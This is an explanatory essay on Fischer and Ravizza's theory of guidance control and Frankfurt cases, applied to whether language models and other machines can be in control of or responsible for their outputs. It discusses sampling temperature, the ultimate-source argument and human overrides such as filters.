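# Reasons-Responsiveness and Guidance Control in Artificial Agents

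## What is guidance control, and how does it differ from being able to do otherwise?

In their 1998 book on moral responsibility, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza use "guidance control" for the control a person must have over an action before others can fairly hold her responsible for it. She has that control when the action comes from her own way of deciding what to do, and that way of deciding is suitably sensitive to reasons, some of them moral. She need not have been able to act differently, though most earlier philosophers thought responsibility required this.

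*Moral Responsibility*, the opening chapter of Fischer and Ravizza's (1998) book, introduces its subject with the example of a broken vase. You come home and find it in pieces on the dining room floor. If a malicious guest smashed it to hurt you, you will resent and blame him. If your clumsy cat knocked it off the shelf, you may be angry with the cat and try to keep it off the furniture, but resentment would be out of place.

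P. F. Strawson, a British philosopher, called such responses "reactive attitudes" in *Freedom and Resentment* (1962). They are the feelings, gratitude among them, with which people respond to the good or ill will they see in one another's conduct. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004), the person wronged typically feels resentment, an onlooker feels indignation on her behalf, and the wrongdoer feels guilt once he sees what he did. For Strawson, holding someone responsible for a wrong consists in being disposed to feel these things towards him, and excusing him means giving them up.

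In *Precis of My Way*, a summary of his essays on responsibility, Fischer (2010) treats Strawson's view as perhaps the most prominent account of what responsibility is, but does not commit himself to it. Being responsible might instead mean being open to moral judgements such as "brave" or "wrong", or being someone whom others may ask for an explanation. His own question is what has to be true of a person for her to be responsible in any of these senses.

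His answer has a control component, which is guidance control, and an epistemic component, which concerns what the person knew. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) gives an example of the epistemic component. Kurt takes John's lunch, having reasonably mistaken it for his own. Kurt was in control of his hands and his choices, but blame seems misplaced because he did not know the lunch was John's.

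### The principle and the threat from determinism

The older view of control rests on the Principle of Alternative Possibilities, the claim that a person is morally responsible for an action only if she could have done otherwise. People seem to appeal to this principle when they excuse themselves by saying "I had no choice" or "I couldn't help it". Suppose Kurt knowingly took someone else's lunch, but a bully forced him to or a neurological disorder compelled him. We feel much less urge to blame him if he had no alternative.

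The trouble starts when this principle meets causal determinism, the thesis that the state of the world in the distant past, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens afterwards. Fischer (1982), in *Responsibility and Control*, gives the resulting argument in its usual form:

1. A person is responsible for what she did only if she could have done otherwise.
2. If determinism is true, nobody could ever have done otherwise.
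3. So if determinism is true, nobody is responsible for anything.

Philosophers who accept the conclusion are incompatibilists about responsibility and determinism, and those who reject it are compatibilists. For a long time both camps took the first premise for granted, and compatibilists disputed the second. They proposed that "she could have done otherwise" means only that she would have done otherwise if she had wanted to, which can be true even in a deterministic world.

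The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one kind of counterexample to this proposal. Danielle has a psychological condition that makes her incapable of wanting to touch a blond dog. Her father, who doesn't know about the condition, offers her a choice between a blond puppy and a black one, and she happily picks up the black one. She would have picked up the blond puppy if she had wanted to, but she could not have wanted to, so in the sense that matters she could not have picked it up.

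### Frankfurt's case

Harry Frankfurt instead denied the first premise in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969). He offered a counterexample that is now the model for a family of "Frankfurt cases". In a simple version, Jones has resolved to shoot Smith. Black wants Jones to do it, preferably unprompted. Black can detect the first sign of wavering, and has secretly arranged a way to manipulate Jones into shooting if he wavers. Jones never does. He shoots Smith for his own reasons, and Black does nothing.

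Jones could not have avoided shooting Smith, or even have decided against it, because Black would have intervened before he made that decision. Yet Jones seems just as guilty as he would be if Black had never existed. Frankfurt's explanation is that Black played no part in causing the shooting. Without Black, Jones would still have shot Smith in the same way and from the same motives. Frankfurt argues that if a fact plays no part in explaining why someone acted, it should not affect how we judge him for the act.

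Frankfurt thinks people accept the excuse "I couldn't have done anything else" because they take it to mean that the person acted because she had no alternative, and that it was not what she really wanted to do. He would therefore replace the principle with a narrower one, that a person is not responsible if she acted *only* because she could not have done otherwise, so Jones would not be excused.

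Frankfurt remarks in a footnote that a machine programmed to do what Black does could take Black's place, as could natural forces with no design behind them. In Fischer's 1982 version, a neurosurgeon has put a device into Jones's brain, and a computer monitors how Jones is inclined to vote, ready to intervene if he leans the wrong way. Philosophers still argue over whether any such case leaves the agent without alternatives, but Frankfurt changed the debate even for those he did not persuade.

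### The locked room and the two cars

The idea that someone can act willingly without an alternative is much older than Frankfurt. In Book II, Chapter XXI of his *Essay* (1689), John Locke imagines a man who is carried, fast asleep, into a room with a person he longs to see, and locked in. He wakes, is delighted with the company, and stays. Locke thinks nobody will doubt that the man stays voluntarily, although he is not at liberty to leave. He concludes that an act can be both voluntary and necessary.

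The locked room illustrates the point but does not refute the Principle of Alternative Possibilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes staying in the room from deciding to stay. Because the door is locked, it is not clear that the man is responsible for staying. He may well be responsible for deciding to stay, but he could have decided to leave and tried the door. Frankfurt's example avoids this problem because the intervener, Black, controls both the decision and the action.

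Fischer uses two car cases to draw the distinction on which his theory rests. In one, he is driving a car that works properly and wants to turn right. He signals, turns the wheel and carefully guides the car round the corner. He could have formed the intention to go left instead, and the car would have gone left.

In the other, he makes the same turn in the same way, but the steering has a fault he does not know about. If he tried to steer in any other direction, the car would veer to the right, just as it does now. He never tries, so the fault never shows. The wheel responds to his hands as it should, and the car follows the path it would have taken with sound steering.

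Fischer holds that he guides the car equally well in both cases, because his intention to turn right produces the turn and he adjusts the wheel as he goes. A driver who jerks the wheel to the right because of a sneeze or seizure causes the car to turn but does not guide it. The driver with faulty steering lacks the power to make the car go somewhere else, so, as Fischer puts it, he controls the car but does not have control *over* its movements.

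The driver has *guidance control* in both cars. *Regulative control* is guidance control plus the power to choose and act differently, and he has it only in the car whose steering works properly. In an interview with Richard Marshall, *deep control death and co*, Fischer describes regulative control as a two-way power, meaning that the agent would be acting freely whichever path she took. The mere possibility of a different event is therefore not enough for regulative control. If a gust of wind might have pushed the car to the left, the driver would gain no extra control.

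Fischer concedes that the example of the car with faulty steering has the same weakness as Locke's room, because the driver could still have decided or tried to turn left. The example still shows that guidance control differs from having alternatives. To argue that responsibility requires only guidance control, Fischer relies mainly on Frankfurt cases, though he thinks other arguments also support the claim, including Strawson's observation that people ordinarily praise and blame someone without first settling whether that person had alternatives.

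### What guidance control consists of

If responsibility does not depend on alternatives, it must depend on how the action actually came about, which Fischer calls the "actual sequence". In 1982 he compared two men, neither of whom can do otherwise. A neurologist directly manipulates the first man's brain, producing all his desires and decisions. Another neurologist stands by, as Black does, but never intervenes in the second man's brain. Only the second man's acts are his own. Fischer wrote of him, "You can be in charge without being in control". At the time, he used "control" to mean the freedom to do otherwise. In his later terms, the second man has guidance control without regulative control.

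Fischer and Ravizza (1998) summarize their account in *Responsibility for Consequences* by saying that an agent has guidance control of an action insofar as the action comes from a mechanism that is the agent's own and is moderately reasons-responsive.

Fischer uses *mechanism* to mean roughly the "way" the action comes about. He says he does not want to turn it into a thing, so the term does not refer to a component in the head. Examples include ordinary practical reasoning and direct electronic stimulation of the brain. He offers no general test for when two mechanisms are the same and relies on intuition about clear cases.

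The theory refers to the mechanism behind an action because Jones himself hardly seems responsive to reasons. If a police car had turned into the street, he would have seen a good reason not to shoot and begun to waver, but Black would then have made him shoot anyway. With Black on guard, Jones shoots whatever reasons he has. Yet his actual shooting came from his own practical reasoning, with no help from Black. If the same reasoning operated without Black, the police car would lead Jones to hold his fire. The theory uses these imaginary alternatives only to identify the kind of process that produced the shooting, much as we learn that a glass is fragile by considering what would happen if it fell, and they don't show that Jones had those alternatives open to him.

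*Reasons-responsiveness* consists of two capacities. *Receptivity* is the capacity to recognise reasons, and the agent must recognise some of them as moral reasons, such as another person's need. *Reactivity* is the capacity to choose and act on the reasons one recognises. People can have one with little of the other. For example, someone may see exactly why she should get up and still stay in bed. *Moderate* reasons-responsiveness sets a stricter standard for recognising reasons than for acting on them.

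The *ownership* condition is meant to exclude cases of manipulation. Someone might secretly use hypnosis or brain stimulation to install a way of deciding that responds well to reasons. Fischer mentions *The Manchurian Candidate*, the story of a man under secret mind control, and says that such a person's practical reasoning is not his own. On his view, people make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for acting from it, which involves coming to see themselves in a certain way.

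Fischer and Ravizza extend their account from actions to the results of actions and to failures to act. Their example is the captain of the *Exxon Valdez*. He was presumably responsible for how he steered his ship, but people mainly wanted to know whether he was responsible for the oil slick.

### Semicompatibilism

Fischer calls his overall position semicompatibilism. It holds that determinism is compatible with moral responsibility, whether or not determinism rules out the ability to do otherwise. A semicompatibilist can therefore grant that nobody in a deterministic world ever has regulative control and still hold people responsible.

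Frankfurt's case alone does not establish this position, as Fischer and others pointed out. In 1982 Fischer argued that an incompatibilist could accept everything Frankfurt had shown about Jones. Determinism is a claim about the actual sequence of events, so it might undermine responsibility directly, whether or not it rules out alternatives. One version of the worry is that if conditions before a person's birth were enough to produce her action, she is not its ultimate source. Fischer takes this seriously, but he has since examined the features of deterministic sequences that might undermine responsibility and concluded that none gives a good reason to think responsibility impossible. Critics who hold that a person must be the ultimate source of her actions will disagree, and for them guidance control is at best part of what responsibility requires.

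The terms came later than the argument. Fischer's *Responsibility and Self Expression* (1999) refers readers for the two kinds of control to his 1994 book *The Metaphysics of Free Will* and to *Responsibility and Control*, his 1998 book with Ravizza, which has the same title as his 1982 article.

Fischer is drawn to this account partly because it makes responsibility stable. He does not think that people's standing as responsible agents should "hang on a thread", so that they would have to give up praise and blame if physicists found that the laws of nature work with 100 per cent probability instead of 99. He adds that this stability is desirable in a theory but is no evidence that the theory is true.

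### Why the question arises for machines

Fischer and Ravizza wrote about people, and their opening chapter begins from the thought that only persons can be morally responsible. When Fischer explains what is valuable about acting freely, he contrasts it with "being a robot", or even a conscious being under the complete control of others. He finds the value in self-expression, because he thinks someone who acts freely adds a sentence to the story of her own life. He cannot place it in making a difference to how things turn out, since he thinks people can act freely without alternatives.

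Fischer makes the remark about robots in passing and does not argue that an artificial system could never have guidance control. His theory also does not require an immaterial mind or agent causation (a special power by which a person, as distinct from any event in her, starts a chain of causes), which are the requirements that would most plainly disqualify such a system. He considers it a weakness in a theory of responsibility to depend on such contested doctrines. His own requirements are still demanding. They include practical reasoning, a grasp of reasons that includes moral ones, acting on those reasons, and a certain view of oneself. Whether a given machine meets any of them depends a good deal on how it works.

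Some machines follow *programmed rules*, which are instructions written by a person. A bank's software may refuse every loan above four times the applicant's income because a programmer wrote that condition. Developers make most current AI through *training* instead. They start with a neural network, a very large arrangement of simple calculations, and run a procedure that repeatedly adjusts the numbers in it, called *weights*, until the outputs improve, judged against examples or by a score. No programmer chooses the weights one by one, and it is hard to tell from reading them why the system produces a given output. A system's *policy* is the function from its inputs to its actions, or to probabilities over possible actions. In a trained system, the weights largely determine the policy.

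A *language model* is a neural network trained on text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to each possible next fragment; a program selects one, adds it to the passage and repeats the process. The *prompt* is the text the model starts from, usually a developer's standing instructions and a user's request. The same model can behave very differently under different prompts. An *agent with tools* is a language model connected to software that carries out some of its outputs as commands, such as searching the web, running code or sending an email. The software returns the results to the model so that it can continue.

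Engineers call such a system an "agent" because it takes actions towards a goal over many steps. Philosophers usually reserve the word for someone who acts for reasons, so a system that engineers call an agent may not be one in this sense.

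## Does it matter whether a machine is deterministic or partly random?

Every language model's output is completely fixed by its inputs, its weights and any random numbers used in the computation. *AI doesn't have free will, not sure about humans*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, makes this point, which is a precise version of the common objection that a program can't be responsible for what it does because it had no choice. But the point does not show that a model lacks guidance control, which requires no power to do otherwise. The objection may also apply to humans. If human brains run on some mixture of determinism and chance too, then by the same reasoning people are not responsible for what they do either.

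Fischer does not want responsibility to "hang on a thread" by depending on whether the laws of nature are deterministic. He would go on holding people responsible if the laws proved to work with 100 per cent probability instead of 99, or with 99 instead of 100. This does not answer sceptics who think determinism destroys responsibility, or those who think chance does.

Language models allow a small version of this comparison, because their operators can turn the randomness on and off.

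### A model with and without sampling

At each step a language model gives every possible next fragment of text a score. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If option *i* has the score *z*ᵢ, its probability is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

Here exp(*x*) is *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*, and the sum on the bottom runs over all the options. *T* is the *temperature*, a number the operator sets. Sampling means choosing an option at random according to these probabilities.

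Suppose a user makes a doubtful request and the model has two options, "refuse" with a score of 2 and "comply" with a score of 0. (Real models choose among many thousands of text fragments, and an answer takes many steps.) At temperature 1, the probability of refusal is *e*² / (*e*² + 1), or 7.39 / 8.39, which is 88 per cent. Halving the temperature has the same effect as doubling the scores, so at 0.5 the probability is *e*⁴ / (*e*⁴ + 1), or 98 per cent. As the temperature approaches 0, the probability of refusal approaches 100 per cent. The formula divides the scores by the temperature, so it doesn't work at 0. At that setting, programs instead take the highest-scoring option every time, which engineers call greedy decoding.

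Fischer's percentages fit the example well. With a gap of about 4.6 between the two scores, the model refuses 99 per cent of the time at temperature 1 and 100 per cent of the time at temperature 0. The change of setting affects one answer in a hundred, and it would be odd if it also determined whether the model could be responsible for the other ninety-nine. The comparison is limited, because Fischer is discussing laws of nature, not software settings, and he assumes that the people he discusses are responsible, which nobody can assume about a model.

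Now suppose the user adds a good reason for the request, such as that she is a pharmacist who needs to know the dangerous dose of a drug to write a warning label. The scores swap, so "comply" has 2 and "refuse" has 0.

| Temperature | Chance of refusal without the reason | Chance of refusal with the reason | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy decoding) | 100% | 0% | 100 |
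| 0.5 | 98% | 2% | 96 |
| 1 | 88% | 12% | 76 |
| 2 | 73% | 27% | 46 |

The pharmacist's reason makes a difference by changing the scores. Raising the temperature makes the model's less likely option more likely, but the output then follows the scores less closely, and at very high temperatures each option has a chance of about 50 per cent whatever the user wrote. A crude program could score refusal at 2 and compliance at 0 whatever the request. At temperature 1 it would have the same two alternatives as the model, with the same probabilities, but it would not be sensitive to reasons at all.

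In *Moral Agency in Silico*, Porter (2024) deliberately excluded randomness by putting moral dilemmas to language models at temperature 0, then added complications such as personal relationships and social pressure. Porter reports that the models adjusted their choices in response to new information, and concludes that a deterministic system can show the kind of free will that compatibilists describe. The experiment supports the modest claim that a model needs no randomness to give different answers to different considerations. It does not establish that the models were responding to good reasons, since a person who changes her moral judgement under social pressure is often ignoring them.

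A temperature above 0 does not guarantee varied behaviour. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) reports that under some conditions models behave almost deterministically even with sampling switched on, and that many models switch between near-deterministic and varied behaviour. This can happen, for example, when one option scores much higher than the others. Under the softmax formula, if two options' scores differ by 10, the lower-scoring one has about one chance in 22,000 of being chosen at temperature 1.

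Most programs also produce their random numbers deterministically, using a fixed procedure that turns a starting number, called a *seed*, into a long sequence of numbers with no obvious pattern. In the example, the program might take the next number between 0 and 1 and refuse if it is below 0.88. If an engineer runs the model again with the same seed and prompt, and the software and hardware do the arithmetic in the same way, the model gives the same answer.

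The engineer could take the random numbers from a physical source of noise instead, and then nobody could repeat the run on demand. The user would notice no difference, and the model would score the options the same way. Yet if responsibility required alternatives that the past leaves open, it might depend on which number generator the engineer installed. This is very close to what Fischer means by responsibility hanging on a thread.

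### The luck objection

Some philosophers think that chance takes away control. Suppose the same beliefs, wishes and character could have led a woman to either of two decisions. Then nothing about her seems to settle which one she makes, and her decision looks like luck.

Fischer (2012), in *The Irrelevance of Counterfactual Intervention*, discusses a form of this objection called the Rollback Argument. Suppose the universe could be rewound many times to the moment when someone starts to deliberate. If her decision is undetermined, she decides one way in some replays and the other way in the rest, even though she starts each in the same state of mind. With people this is only a thought experiment, but anyone can do it with a language model. Given the same doubtful request a thousand times at temperature 1, with a new seed each time, the model in the example would refuse about 880 times and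 comply about 120 times, and the difference would be due only to the random draw.

To answer the objection, Fischer changes the Frankfurt case. Black can still control Jones's brain, and Jones is about to vote for Obama. Just before Jones decides, Black flips a coin. If it lands tails, Black will make Jones vote for Romney, and if it lands heads, he will leave Jones alone. It lands heads, and Jones votes for Obama for his own reasons. Jones's state of mind did not guarantee this vote, and some replays would end differently. Still, his reasoning led to his decision exactly as it would have if Black had been absent. Fischer concludes that the possibility of replays ending differently does not by itself rule out control, and that guidance control is compatible with both determinism and indeterminism.

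This reply helps a sampled model less than it helps Jones. Black's coin is outside Jones's reasoning and adds nothing to that reasoning when it lands heads. The random draw is a step in producing every sampled output, as if Jones had finished deliberating and then rolled a die weighted towards the candidate he preferred. His reasons would explain the weighting, but not why the unlikely side came up. The luck objection therefore has most force against the 120 answers that went against the model's scores, much less against the 880 that followed them, and none at temperature 0.

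The objection also applies to people, if chance events in the brain help settle what they decide. Philosophers first aimed it at *libertarians*, who believe that people have free will and that determinism would rule it out. Fischer points out that Robert Kane, a leading libertarian, agrees that an alternative that would happen only by accident adds no control. Kane requires the person to be acting voluntarily whichever way she goes, and a random draw does not help meet that requirement.

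### Alternatives at the level of agency

One can accept all this about sampling and still think that free will requires alternatives. The philosopher Christian List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, takes this view. He argues that a deterministic machine could have the alternatives that matter, because they exist at the level at which we describe it as an agent. On his account, a person or system has free will if it meets three conditions:

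1. *Intentional agency*: it pursues goals, and acts on states such as beliefs and desires.
2. *Alternative possibilities*: there are different courses of action it could take.
3. *Causal control*: its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

List explains causal control with the example of raising his arm to vote "yes" in a committee. His intention makes the difference if he would not have raised his arm without that intention, and would still have raised his arm with it in similar circumstances. For an AI system, the test is whether its goals and its picture of the world sometimes explain its actions better than the details of its algorithm do.

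Because of the second condition, List disagrees with Frankfurt and Fischer about cases like Martin Luther's. When Luther refused to take back his criticism of the Catholic Church, he allegedly said, "Here I stand; I can do no other". Daniel Dennett, the philosopher who most influenced List's account, treats this as a free choice by a man who could not have chosen differently. List thinks Luther could have recanted, but only by abandoning his values, which he was not prepared to do.

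List argues that a system can be deterministic at the micro level and still have alternatives at the macro level. A *micro-level* description of a computer covers the operations in its logic gates, and a *macro-level* description covers its beliefs, goals and choices. Many different micro-level states can amount to the same macro-level state. Even if each micro-level state has only one possible future, those futures can differ, so the macro-level state they share may have several.

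Menges (2021), in *Free will, determinism, and the right levels of description*, illustrates List's idea with a human example. A man at his desk wants a glass of water, and either of two arrangements of particles could underlie that desire. One leads him to get up at once, and the other leads him to finish his paragraph first. Each arrangement has only one physical future, but the same desire, described in psychological terms, can lead to either action.

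A seeded language model gives a rough parallel. If we know the model's instructions and the user's request but not the seed, both refusal and compliance are possible. Knowing the seed as well rules out one of them. But List's argument does not depend on sampling, because even at temperature 0, a description of a system's goals and beliefs omits many details that help determine its output.

Menges himself doubts that alternatives of this kind are enough. He imagines a woman, Afia, who wants water and gets up to fetch it. We later learn which physical state underlay her desire, and that this state could only have led to her getting up. Her desire, described in psychological terms, was compatible with her staying in her chair, yet it seems natural to conclude that she could have done nothing to stay there. Menges thinks this is an ordinary sense of "could not have done otherwise", and that physical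 determinism explains why it applies to her.

*No Easy Compatibilism*, a 2025 article on List and two other philosophers, reaches a similar conclusion using the Consequence Argument, which starts from the premise that nobody has any choice about the distant past or the laws of nature. If determinism is true, the past and the laws together entail everything people do, so nobody has any choice about what they do. List replies that the argument mixes up levels by drawing a conclusion about agents from premises about physics. But he also accepts that a person's psychological state cannot vary unless her physical state does. Given determinism, this means that fixing the entire physical past and the laws leaves only one possible future at every level. The article concludes that List must allow the past or the laws to vary when he asks what a person can do, as older compatibilists openly did despite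 the drawbacks.

This criticism seems right about what List needs to explain, but it doesn't settle whether his view should be rejected. Both criticisms are about people, but they would apply equally well to machines. Fischer can leave the dispute unresolved because he does not think responsibility requires alternatives at any level.

### Which machines would qualify?

List denies that a chess computer has free will, although it appears to meet his conditions easily. It considers the moves that the rules allow, ranks them by a measure of success and plays the best. But he argues that we can explain it just as well without mentioning choice, because a mathematical function maps each position on the board to a fixed next position. He treats a thermostat the same way. We could describe it as "believing" that the room is too cold, but the mechanical explanation is simpler and leaves nothing out.

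List would attribute free will to a system only if treating it as making choices explains its behavior clearly better than the alternatives do. He thinks people pass this test, and that an AI system would too if it were so complex that other explanations were unworkable in practice. Being predictable would not count against it. List's friends know he dislikes alcohol and can predict what he will order in a restaurant, but he still chooses what to order.

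One might object that the test measures the limits of our understanding, since a large network would seem to lose its free will if engineers found a simple account of how it works. List can reply that, on his view, a good explanation is evidence of agency and does not create it, so the engineers would have discovered that they were wrong about the network. This reply is fair, but it makes any verdict based on complexity provisional. In principle, that includes verdicts about people, since neuroscience could find a simple account of how they work.

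In *Artificial intelligence and free will*, Martela (2025) applies the three conditions to systems that combine a language model with memory, planning and the means to carry out their plans. He examines Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, and "Spitenik", a fictional killer drone with the cognitive functions of present-day unmanned aircraft. He concludes that both meet all three conditions, and that this holds broadly for current agents built on language models. According to *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, an announcement from his employer, Aalto University, he thinks we need to assume that such agents have free will in order to understand and predict them.

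Martela calls this "functional" free will and distinguishes it from "physical" free will. List objects that the label makes it sound like a lesser kind, because he thinks free will exists only at the level of agents. Martela also concludes that existing systems qualify, while List mainly wants to establish what the test should be. Martela's conclusion depends on the claim that no simpler explanation of these agents is adequate, and a fictional drone can illustrate that claim but is not evidence for it.

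List and Martela both hold that free will is necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility. For List, responsibility also requires moral agency, including the ability to think in moral terms. He considers it plausible that great apes have free will in his sense, although animals largely lack this ability.

*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) objects that List blurs the line between "functional autonomy" and the free will that grounds responsibility, and that companies could exploit this by blaming their systems. The objection is a little unfair, since List separates free will from responsibility. The article also sets a higher standard for free will, which is the capacity to revise one's ultimate aims in light of what one values. It argues that this capacity presupposes consciousness and the reactive attitudes, and that no current AI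 system has it. Unlike List, Fischer does not require alternative possibilities, but he does require responsiveness to moral reasons and ownership, which List's three conditions leave out. A system could therefore pass List's test and still lack guidance control.

### Is sampling a kind of choice?

In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that language models are not morally responsible for anything. Some programs sample only from a few of the most probable fragments of text, or from the smallest set whose probabilities add up to a chosen total. In his view, no such method amounts to weighing options or committing to one. The randomness explains why the same prompt can produce different answers, but it does not make the model the author of those answers.

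Keshet is surely right about sampling, and his point would also count against any theory that located human freedom in random events in the brain. He agrees with Fischer that free will does not depend on indeterminism as such, so his case against language models has to rest on something other than sampling or determinism.

Keshet's argument rests on two requirements. A responsible agent must be able to see its actions as its own, and its thoughts must have meaning for the agent itself. Keshet illustrates the second with a thermometer showing 22°C. The reading is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, and if it is wrong, the thermometer is faulty but not mistaken. A person who wrongly thinks there is a dog in the yard is mistaken, because the thought means something to her. Keshet holds that a language model's outputs are like the thermometer's reading, and that statistical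 correlations, not reasons, govern them.

The fact that a machine works statistically is weak support for the claim that it does not respond to reasons. We can describe a person's decision as a series of electrical and chemical events without mentioning reasons, but it does not follow that she had none. Keshet's claims about meaning and ownership would not rule out reasons for people, since he thinks people's thoughts have meaning for them, but those claims need separate arguments.

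His account of training is also incomplete. He writes that models learn to predict the next fragment of human text and that sampling plays no part in training. Developers now also use *reinforcement learning*, in which a model samples whole answers and the training procedure adjusts its weights to make highly rated answers more likely. The scores the model later gives "refuse" and "comply" may therefore partly reflect how its earlier answers were rated. This makes simple imitation of text a poor summary of how the model came to act as it does, though it does not show that the model understands reasons.

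### The ultimate source

*Source incompatibilists* think that determinism undermines responsibility directly, by preventing anyone from being the ultimate source of her actions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person is the ultimate source of an action only if something necessary for it begins with her and nothing outside her was enough to bring that thing about. Nobody meets this requirement in a deterministic world.

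The argument looks decisive when applied to a language model at temperature 0. The output follows from the prompt and the weights, and the weights came from a training process that people designed and ran. Sampling does not make the model the origin of its output. If the sampler uses an ordinary seed, the output still follows from prior conditions. A physical noise source may mean that the past does not determine the output, but the new element then comes from the noise source, not the model.

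If determinism is true, though, people fail the same test. Their genes and upbringing, and whatever produced those, correspond to the weights. Compatibilists rarely deny this, but most, including Fischer, argue that responsibility does not require anyone to be an ultimate source. List similarly argues that a judge who required defendants to have controlled everything that formed their characters could never hold anyone responsible. In a survey he cites, almost 60 per cent of professional philosophers described themselves as compatibilists.

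One consistent way to use this argument against machines but not people is the libertarian's. She can hold that some human decisions are undetermined and truly begin with the person, while nothing of the kind happens in a computer. The difference between a deterministic machine and a human being would then matter a great deal to her. But she needs evidence that human decisions are undetermined in the right way, and she has to explain why such a decision belongs to the person and is not just luck.

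## Does a human's power to override a machine change whether the machine is in control?

Many machines operate under a person or program that can stop or correct them. A safety driver can brake a self-driving car, a factory robot has an off switch, and a filter checks what a chatbot has written before the user sees it. This power to override a machine does not by itself show that the machine is never in control. Black had the power to override Jones too, but he never used it, and Jones shot Smith for his own reasons.

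The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats Fischer and Ravizza's everyday version of the case. Sally is learning to drive in a car with two sets of controls. She turns the car to the right, which suits her instructor. If she had started to go any other way, he would have turned it to the right himself. Like the driver with the faulty steering, Sally guides the car although it could not have gone anywhere else.

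Her instructor has less power than Black, because he can take control of the car but not of her decisions. Most real overrides are like the instructor's. The brake stops the car whatever its software has computed, and the filter blocks a message the chatbot has already written.

Real overrides also differ in purpose from Black's, since a safety driver is there to prevent harm, whereas Black makes a crime unavoidable. If the car stops for a pedestrian when an alert driver would have stopped it anyway, we can ask whether the car deserves any credit. But if the car hits the pedestrian, the driver's power to brake evidently did not make the collision unavoidable, so we cannot excuse the car on the grounds that this power left it no alternative.

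### Four ways an override can be involved

For Fischer, guidance control depends on the sequence of events that actually led to the action, so we need to know what part the override played in that sequence. Sometimes it plays none, as when a car's software brakes for a pedestrian and the driver's foot never moves. If the software had guidance control over the braking, the driver's unused override doesn't take that control away. But the software lacks regulative control over whether the car stops, because the driver would have stopped it if the software hadn't.

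Responsibility for the result of the braking may need separate treatment. Peter van Inwagen proposed that a person is responsible for a consequence of her action only if she could have prevented it. On that view, the car might deserve credit for braking but not for the pedestrian's survival, because the driver would have saved the pedestrian anyway. Rowe offers a counterexample in which you throw a switch that sends a train onto a track where someone has tied up a dog. Unknown to you, another person would have thrown the switch if you had not. Rowe holds that you caused the dog's death and are responsible for it, even though the dog would have died in any case.

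If the driver does slam on the brake, she is the one who stops the car. Fischer treats Black's electronic stimulation of the brain as a different mechanism from ordinary reasoning, and the driver's foot is likewise a different mechanism from the software. So the software has neither guidance nor regulative control over the stop. It may still have had guidance control over what it did earlier, such as maintaining the car's speed as the pedestrian stepped out.

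A filter that checks every output is harder to classify. Suppose a system writes emails, and each is sent only after the filter releases it. The release helps to cause the sending, so the filter is part of the actual sequence even when it approves everything. We can judge how much this matters by asking, as Frankfurt did about Black, whether what happened, or why, would have been different without the constraint. If the filter releases an email unaltered, the system would have sent the same email, produced in the same way, without the filter. The system therefore keeps guidance control over that email, though it has no regulative control over sending anything the filter would block.

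A filter that rewrites emails, or picks one draft out of ten, fails this test. The email then comes from the system and the filter together, so we have to ask whether the combination responds to reasons. With a good filter, a model that drafted threatening and polite emails indiscriminately might send only polite ones, but its own drafting would still be insensitive to the reasons against threats.

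Finally, the machine may have information about the override and act differently because of it. Frankfurt's article discusses three men who each decide to do something before someone threatens them with a terrible penalty unless they do it. The first is so stubborn that the threat has no effect on him. The second panics, forgets his decision and acts from fear alone, and Frankfurt thinks he can hardly be responsible for the act. The third takes the threat seriously and would have given in to it, but he acts on his original decision, and Frankfurt thinks the threat doesn't affect his responsibility.

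Now suppose a system's instructions state that an operator will shut it down if it starts to share customers' data, and the system keeps the data private. The warning alters the actual sequence only if it changes what the system does or why. Even then, the system may still have guidance control. A motorist who slows down because she sees a police car is still guiding her car and responding to a reason, though not a moral one, and she deserves little credit. The system's guidance control depends on whether the same mechanism would also respond to moral reasons.

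Telling a system that it can be overridden does not itself remove its alternatives. Frankfurt considers the objection that a threatened man can still defy the threat and accept the penalty. A shutdown that comes before any data leaves the company does remove the alternative of sharing it, whatever the system's instructions contain. Frankfurt also admits that it would be very hard to tell which motive moved the threatened man. A developer can at least delete the warning and run the program again, although getting the same output would not prove that the reasons were the same.

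### Is there always some alternative left?

The claim that an unused override doesn't remove responsibility relies on Frankfurt's example, which many philosophers reject. Some reply that Jones still has a small alternative, which Fischer calls a "flicker of freedom". Jones could have shown an inclination to decide the other way, which would have prompted Black to act. In a version the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Naylor, Jones could have failed to do the deed *on his own*, since he would then have done it only because Black made him.

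Fischer answers that the alternative must be *robust*. If people are responsible because they have alternatives, the mere possibility of something else happening cannot be enough. The alternative must at least involve voluntary behaviour, and when Black takes over, Jones does nothing voluntarily. *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise*, a set of teaching notes, similarly points out that the sign that triggers Black's device comes before a decision and is not the outcome of deliberation.

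Defenders of flickers have two replies. Some say the flicker matters because it indicates that nothing determined Jones's decision. This is a large concession, because the alternative is then only evidence of what makes Jones responsible. Others say that failing to decide on one's own counts as doing otherwise, in a broad sense of "doing". This keeps the Principle of Alternative Possibilities but makes it much easier to satisfy than most people who rely on it would expect.

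How much of an alternative a machine still has depends on when the override acts. A filter that blocks finished messages still lets the chatbot produce a complete insult, which is more than a flicker. An automatic cut-off that responds to the first trace of an insult in the chatbot's processing leaves only that trace, so of the two, only the cut-off is much like Black.

Some philosophers also defend the principle by arguing that Jones keeps the *general* ability to do otherwise. A man stranded in the wilderness, miles from any car, can still drive in the sense that he has the skill. In the same sense, a chatbot behind a filter can still insult people. Critics doubt that people mean this kind of ability when they say someone could have done otherwise.

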